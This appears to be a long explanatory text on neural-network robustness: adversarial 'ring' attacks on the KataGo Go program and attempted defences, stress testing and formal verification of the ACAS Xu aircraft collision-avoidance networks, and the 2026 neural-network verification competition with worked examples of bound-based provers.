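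Programs trained to cooperate can fail in the same way. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a program that scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversarial partner. The partner exploited the program's reliance on the two passing each other clockwise, rather than simply sabotaging the task.

### The ring

In the fatal position, a large group of KataGo's stones forms a closed loop, with attacking stones both inside and outside it. KataGo has to capture the stones inside or break through the ones outside before the group runs out of liberties, the empty points next to its stones.

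In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo played Black:

1. Around move 20, White started a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead.
2. Black's stones around it gradually joined up into a ring.
3. From move 74, White slowly enclosed the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves.
4. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring, and with it the game.

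In such games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until late in play, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo's search can miss a capture that is only a few moves away because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions, so the misjudgement can recur at each step. More search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight. The attacker partly made up for this by setting longer traps. When KataGo had 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after its last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in games with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, even a billion visits did not produce a correct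 move.

People can learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player and a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the top KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Much weaker players may be able to do it too. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a 5 kyu player, an intermediate amateur, who reported a success.

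Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and a player of its strength should never win. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by playing the strategy himself, and other people used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

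### Why a ring causes the error

Wu proposed an explanation based on how KataGo's network processes the board. Each layer of this convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information from distant points arrives gradually, over many layers. A simple way to count liberties in such a network is to keep a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties to the count received from the neighbour on one side and sending the result to the neighbour on the other.

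In a row of four stones with one liberty each, the second stone receives a count of 1 from the left and 2 from the right. Adding its own liberty gives the correct total of 4. In a ring of 20 such stones, the counts keep circulating. After 30 layers, each stone has received 30 from each side, so its total is 61 instead of 20. The group looks very safe when it may be about to be captured. Small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole ring. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

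Experiments that edit the board support part of this explanation. Wu found that the misjudgement disappears when he cuts the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues also cut the ring, changing as little as one stone, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically even though the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same.

They then compared the network's internal values for the two positions. A channel is a set of values in one layer, with one value for each point on the board. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on rings. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone did not cause these board-wide differences.

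These channels respond to rings, but they may not cause the error. The two networks already differed clearly around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether the evaluation would change. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* does identify a cause for a different pattern, the ladder, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. It traces Leela Zero's judgement of ladders to a very small set of components in the network.

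### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose layers can directly combine information from any two points on the board. They trained new attackers against each defence, so these were adaptive attacks.

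| Defence | Win rate of an earlier attacker | Win rate of a renewed attack | Attacker's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings added to training | 0% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Below 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

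All the attacks in the table use rings of different shapes and sizes. Another attack on the first defence used no ring and instead led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing one back. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

The nine rounds gave some protection. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately, with 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened the program, which lost 66% of games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

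The transformer's 467% is high because the target had trained for only a short time and the figure includes all the training of the original attacker. The extra training for this attack took less compute than the transformer's own training. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer without ever having trained against one, so convolution cannot be the only cause of the weakness.

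Go has no natural equivalent of epsilon, so Tseng and colleagues instead define a program as human-robust if letting a person of ordinary skill make some of its decisions would not substantially improve its results. None of the defended programs meets this definition, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could beat every ring attack by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

### A missing concept or a gap in the data

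These results could mean that KataGo never learned the concept of a living group, only rules of thumb that usually give the same answer. They could also mean that it did learn the concept, but its training data lacked one narrow class of positions, those with large rings.

The gap explanation fits the fact that KataGo judges the same stones correctly once the ring is cut. It also fits the first results of Wu's repair, in which a few tenths of a percent of training games greatly changed the network's judgement of many rings within two months. But well over a year of such training should have closed a narrow gap, and new attackers kept finding rings that the network misjudged, although a person who can defend against one can easily defend against the others.

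In a later comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, Wu attributes the weakness to the huge variety of rings, which differ in size, in the state of the stones inside and in how many liberties each group has. Too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings, and self-play produces too few of them to teach each kind separately. This favours a moderate version of the first reading, in which KataGo learned a procedure that matches the concept on ordinary groups but fails on many rings. The shortage of data explains why training did not correct it.

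Self-play may reinforce the error. If both copies of a program treat a vulnerable ring as safe, neither attacks it, so it survives and the game's result seems to confirm their judgement. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found such errors in two small games whose correct results are known. Players won from losing positions against copies of themselves, so the network learned from the wrong result. In one test where ordinary self-play failed badly, adding a training signal based on the rule for perfect play solved the problem.

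The network's design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the pure transformer's losses rose from 2.5% to 78% when it faced an attacker trained against it.

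A better way to test the two readings would be to train a network on some kinds of ring and measure its errors on other kinds, chosen in advance. If the problem is a gap in the data, a moderate number of examples should also reduce errors on the kinds left out, but if the network lacks the concept, it will need examples of each kind. The renewed attacks come close to this test and suggest that the concept is missing, but an attacker looks for the worst remaining case and can succeed even if training has fixed most others.

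A second test would copy the values of the suspect channels from a position with a broken ring into the network's processing of the same position with the ring intact. If KataGo then evaluated the group correctly, the later layers would be able to detect a group in danger, and the error would lie in the information they receive. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo now has transformer networks, so researchers could also run the first test on a strong program of a different design.

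## Aircraft collision avoidance: from stress tests to early proofs about neural networks

Unlike a Go program, an aircraft collision avoidance system usually faces no attacker. Two aircraft come too close because of a late turn, a steep climb or a slow reaction. Any avoidance system can fail with enough bad luck, so engineers want to know which failures are most likely and to prove that certain failures cannot happen. Researchers tried both on a family of systems called ACAS X.

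### ACAS X and its score tables

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) monitors nearby aircraft and advises how to avoid them. The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advisories such as "climb" and replaces an older system, TCAS. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, adds horizontal advisories, which tell the aircraft to turn. Both are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory can cause a near mid-air collision by sending the aircraft towards the other one.

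The developers of ACAS X did not write its rules by hand. They divided all possible encounters into a grid of states and computed a score Q for each advisory in each state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the computation. It starts with all scores at zero and repeatedly applies

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

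R(s, a) is the immediate reward for advisory a in state s, including penalties for near collisions and for raising alerts. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The constant γ gives later rewards less weight, which makes the scores converge. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

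For horizontal advisories in ACAS Xu, a state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

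This gives 120 million states and 600 million scores, which take up more than 2 gigabytes. That is too much for the older computers that aviation authorities have already certified, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Their loss function put extra weight on errors that could change which advisory ranked first. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory.

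To recover the speed, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs five scores. In the version that later researchers verified, each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks led to slightly fewer near collisions than the table, 1.45 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47. But a network is a continuous function, and infinitely many untested encounters lie between the simulated ones.

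### Searching for the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for failures in prototypes of ACAS Xa while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to s_T being a near collision.

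Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, and x_t is the disturbance at that step, such as a pilot's decision to turn. The factor p(x_t | s_t) measures how likely that disturbance is, according to a statistical model of air traffic based on radar data.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a game for a learning program that controls the disturbances. At each step the program receives the logarithm of p as a reward, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. At the end it receives a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, and otherwise a penalty equal to the smallest distance between them. Because the penalty shrinks as the aircraft get closer, it guides the search even before the program has found a failure.

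The program used a tree search similar to KataGo's. The researchers had ACAS X only as compiled software, so the program could not read or set the system's internal state. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produced the same encounter, so the program could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to that point.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so this isn't a failure rate. In one case the system issued a climb advisory to the pilot of the higher aircraft. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and in that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude. The pilot then climbed from below towards the other aircraft, and the system reversed the advisory too late.

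With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these encounters exposed a weakness in how the systems on different aircraft coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs to agree on which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the other two fly around it, but in these encounters all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

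Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched 27,000 sequences in each direction and found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X also did better in larger random simulations, with a risk of near collision 17% to 54% lower than with TCAS.

Ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters when it had the same computing time as the tree search. But when the tree search finds no near collision, one may still be possible, just as an image classifier may still be vulnerable after an attack on it fails.

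### Reluplex: verification as a constraint problem

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to remove that uncertainty for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Their verifier starts from the negation of the specification. For example, to prove that an output always stays below 0.6, it searches for an input that makes the output 0.6 or more. The proof succeeds if the verifier can show that no such input exists.

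Everything in such a query except the ReLU units is linear. The permitted inputs are ranges, each weighted sum is an equation, and the negated specification is an inequality. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve linear problems. It first gives the variables values that satisfy the equations, even if some values are outside their permitted ranges. It then picks an out-of-range variable and moves it back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of range and nothing it depends on can move further in the right direction, the problem has no solution.

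A ReLU unit is linear while it is on and while it is off, but not as a whole. A verifier could try both cases for every unit and solve each combination with the simplex method. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids most of these case splits by treating ReLU units as simplex treats ranges. It represents each unit by two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate f = max(0, b). When it reaches a unit that violates this equation, it changes b or f to repair it. It splits the problem into the two cases only for a unit it has already repaired several times (five, in the experiments).

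For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x). The specification is that y stays below 0.6, so the query is whether y can reach 0.6. The constraints are b₁ = x − 0.5, b₂ = 0.5 − x, y = f₁ + f₂ and y ≥ 0.6, along with the two ReLU conditions, f₁ = ReLU(b₁) and f₂ = ReLU(b₂).

1. Start with x = 0, which gives b₁ = −0.5 and b₂ = 0.5, and set f₁, f₂ and y to 0. Since y is too small, raise it to 0.6 by raising f₁ to 0.6.
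2. Now f₁ does not match b₁. Repair the unit by raising b₁ to 0.6. The equation for b₁ then makes x equal to 1.1, which is out of range.
3. Move x back to 1. This lowers b₁ to 0.5, and the unit needs repair again. Lowering f₁ to 0.5 would make y too small, and f₂ cannot make up the difference because b₂ is now −0.5.
4. After several such repairs, split on the first unit. If b₁ ≥ 0, then x is at least 0.5, f₂ is 0, and y = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If b₁ ≤ 0, then x is at most 0.5, f₁ is 0, and y = 0.5 − x, which is again at most 0.5.

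Neither case reaches 0.6, so the specification holds. A verifier that takes the worst case for each unit separately could not have proved this. It would bound f₁ and f₂ at 0.5 each, which shows only that y is at most 1.

Reluplex also tightens the ranges of variables as it goes, which makes the split unnecessary in this example. For y to reach 0.6 when f₂ is at most 0.5, f₁ must be at least 0.1, so x must be at least 0.6. By the same reasoning, f₂ must be at least 0.1, so x must be at most 0.4, and no x satisfies both conditions. Katz and colleagues found that, with this tightening, splitting on about 10% of the units in the aircraft networks was often enough to determine which case applied to all the rest.

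### Why no shortcut works for every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve all such problems in a reasonable time.

The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

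1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add up the results. The sum can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

The construction must also stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The published proof is meant to do this by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. That doesn't work as printed, because every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement (x = 0.5 gives 0). Requiring the two-unit network from the worked query to output 0.5 repairs the proof, because it does so only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

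NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a verifier can still be fast on networks that people use. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers answered three within the four-hour limit.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

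The main experiment tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all the networks. One property is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The precise version covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks tested.

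Another property says that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or output "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network does neither. Simulations had already shown that the network differed from the table in this situation, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for settled cases |
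|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never ranked worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
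| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
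| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be harmless, and the fault was in the specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable.

Katz and colleagues also checked one network for adversarial examples near five inputs. For one of these inputs, Reluplex found an adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025.

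The algorithm behind these proofs is sound, but rounding errors from floating-point arithmetic could make the program that runs it unsound. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still use the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and they now allow 116 seconds for each of 186 queries. Reluplex took about 1,550 times that limit on property 6. The comparison is rough because the machines are newer, and many of today's verifiers run on graphics processors and rely mainly on fast calculations of bounds.

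Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues were working on image classifiers at the same time. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), they started from a region of possible perturbations around an image and a set of small manipulations, such as scratches or changes in lighting. Their program exhaustively searched a finite grid of altered images, working through the network layer by layer. Katz and colleagues objected that the result holds only if the grid represents the whole region, since a misclassified point could lie between grid points. The objection applies less to the images, whose pixels take only whole-number values, than to the values inside the network.

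### From the network to the aircraft

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Property 3, for example, covers speeds and distances at which two aircraft flying straight at each other would meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to help. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "sanity checks". Safety depends on a loop in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network receives a new state a second later.

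To verify the whole loop, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X: VerticalCAS, which advises climbing or descending, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Their method computes every state that an encounter could reach:

1. Divide the states into small cells, and use a neural network verifier to list every advisory that could occur anywhere in each cell.
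2. Mark all cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat step 3 until it marks a near collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

Suppose in one cell the intruder is flying level, 200 to 220 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is 204.1 to 226.1 feet above, and the aircraft is descending at 10.2 to 12.2 feet per second. The method marks every cell that overlaps these ranges. Some marked states may be impossible in reality, so a marked near collision does not prove the system is unsafe. But if the set of marked cells stops changing and includes no near collision,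 the system is safe at all future times, provided the aircraft stay within the assumed limits on their motion.

VerticalCAS passed this test against intruders in level flight, even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof no longer held with a three-second pilot delay, because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer had to add a rule against repeated reversals to restore safety.

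The proof for HorizontalCAS took 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 hours of processor time. It assumed that the aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, that the intruder never turns, and that the aircraft turns at exactly the expected rate. Relaxing the assumptions about turn rates even slightly made a near collision reachable in the analysis, until the researchers retrained the networks to issue alerts more readily. They could not prove safety for aircraft of equal speed.

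Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks over the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method rounds each state to a grid before passing it to the network, so a finite number of runs covers every possible input. It then works backwards from all possible near collisions to check whether any could have started with the aircraft out of range of each other.

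The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without the rounding, and the original networks failed too. In one, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns the aircraft back into that path. In another, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although both values represent the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

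Reluplex had proved property 3 for these same networks. That proof covers a single decision in a small set of situations, so the collisions don't contradict it. The collisions don't contradict the HorizontalCAS result either, because Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of ACAS Xu safe at the same two fixed speeds, in about a minute. They also proved the rounded version safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but the original networks failed again at 964 feet per second.

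Random testing would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were closing vertically as well as horizontally. The batches averaged 0.07 near collisions each, so most had none. Across all 150 million encounters, the fastest aircraft in a near collision was flying at 343 feet per second.

Starting from the control loop can also produce a better specification for the network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) begin with rules for which actions are allowed in each state and a proof that any controller obeying them is safe for an unlimited time. For a car following another, the rules always allow full braking, but allow coasting or accelerating only when the gap and relative speed meet certain conditions. The specification then requires the network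 to choose an allowed action in every state the safety proof covers. A verifier can check this one decision at a time, and the proof about the rules extends the result to the whole journey.

Such rules are hard to verify because most verifiers accept only linear specifications, and these rules contain products and squares of variables, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that breaks the problem into linear pieces and uses exact methods where the approximation is too coarse. They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance. For some previous advisories, they proved in about 0.3 hours that the network stays safe indefinitely. For another, they found that the network could reverse its advice unsafely. The program can list all the regions where such failures occur, so developers can retrain the network or hand control to a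 backup system in those regions.

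## The annual verification competition: how provers work and what they can prove in 2026

Reluplex, the verifier that proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, took about two days for one of its proofs. Developers have since built much faster verifiers, which they have compared every year from 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The leading verifiers first calculate bounds on what a network can output, and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

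### Bounds and splits

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The specification is that y is never more than 2.5.

The quickest method, interval bounds, computes the worst case for each unit separately, as in the proof for the three-pixel network. Each of the two sums lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the specification because it allows both units to output 2 at the same time, although the first does so only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1.

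Linear relaxation avoids part of this error by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The graph of a ReLU has a bend in it, but over a known range a straight line can stay above it. For z between −2 and 2, the line 0.5z + 1 meets the graph at both ends and lies above it in between. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea to networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until only the inputs are left.

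A bound of 3 is still too high, so the verifier turns to branch and bound. It picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and calculates a new bound for each:

1. If the first unit is off, y is just ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2. This case is settled.
2. If the first unit is on, y is at most (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. The verifier splits this case again, on the second unit.
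3. If both units are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
4. If the first is on and the second is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The specification therefore holds, and the true maximum of y is 2, reached at x₁ = 1. Two units can be on or off in four combinations, but the verifier needed only three final cases because its bound settled the first without splitting it further. In a network with hundreds of units, nearly all the savings come from settling cases early, so tighter bounds can be worth the extra time they take to compute.

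Some verifiers use zonotopes, which describe all the values a layer can take as a linear expression plus error terms with fixed ranges. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) equals 0.5z + e for some e between 0 and 1. Adding the two units gives y = x₁ + e₁ + e₂, which is again at most 3. Every undecided ReLU adds an error term, so their number grows from layer to layer. A verifier can limit the number of terms to save time, but it loses precision, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes.

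### What alpha and beta optimise

The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Its name refers to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten its bounds. The same small network can show what they do if the specification is now that y is at least −0.5. (Interval bounds prove this at once, since a ReLU is never negative, but the example keeps the arithmetic short.)

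A lower bound on y requires a line below each ReLU, and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 works. If α is 1 for both units, the result is y ≥ 2x₁, which only shows that y is at least −2. If α is 0 for both, the result is y ≥ 0, which proves the specification. CROWN sets these slopes by a fixed rule, while α,β-CROWN improves them step by step using the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes.

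The β values matter after a split. In the case where both units are on, y = 2x₁, and the minimum of 2x₁ over all permitted inputs is −2, at x₁ = −1. But x₁ = −1 doesn't belong to this case, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot then both be positive. To make use of that, the verifier subtracts multiples of the two sums. Neither sum is negative in this case, so for any β₁ and β₂ of at least 0,

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

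The bound is still −2 when both β values are 0, but when both are 1, everything on the right cancels and y is at least 0.

Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, though a poor choice can make the bound too loose to be useful. α,β-CROWN can therefore search for a proof that no input breaks the specification using the same fast, approximate gradient methods that attackers use to search for such an input. It can run these methods on many cases at once on a graphics processor.

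### Rules and results in 2026

Thirteen verifiers from eleven teams took part in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven in the previous year's final ranking. The organisers ran all the verifiers themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the main ("regular") track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

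A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing if it gives no answer, and −150 points for an incorrect answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and they run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the other verifier's proof counts as incorrect. If nobody finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points.

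The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the regular track. The last column includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
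| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner settled 3,164 instances, or 93.8%. Three verifiers settled every ACAS Xu query within the time limit, including the five that Reluplex had timed out on.

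The 93.8% does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a user's own network. Participants propose the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24. Several proposers also removed instances they considered too easy. Teams are allowed to choose different settings for each benchmark, which takes expertise an ordinary user may lack.

SuperSimple gives some idea of what a user can expect without that expertise. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, deliberately made it basic. It attacks the network with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It settled 46% of the instances without ever splitting a problem into cases.

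### Why verifiers also attack

More than a third of the winner's answers were counterexamples. A verifier that only searched for proofs would get no result on false specifications. If the specification for the small network were that y is at most 1.9, no amount of calculating bounds and splitting cases would produce a proof, because y can reach 2. An attack finds a counterexample almost at once. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, both units are on and y = 2x₁ = 1, so the gradient points towards a larger x₁. Following it leads to x₁ = 1, where y is 2.

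Many verifiers therefore try an attack before attempting a proof. NNV, for example, first tries a fixed number of inputs. A failed attack takes only a few seconds.

Using an ordinary PGD attack, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but using bounds alone, it found only 27% as many proofs. The choice of instances explains part of the gap in proofs. The proposers of the benchmarks based on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs, had removed images that plain CROWN could handle, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either.

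On some benchmarks, attacks produced all the results. One of these benchmarks tests German traffic sign recognisers, which are compact networks whose weights are all 1 or −1 in most layers. The specifications allow changes of between 1 and 15 brightness levels per pixel. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

### How large a network can be

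The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

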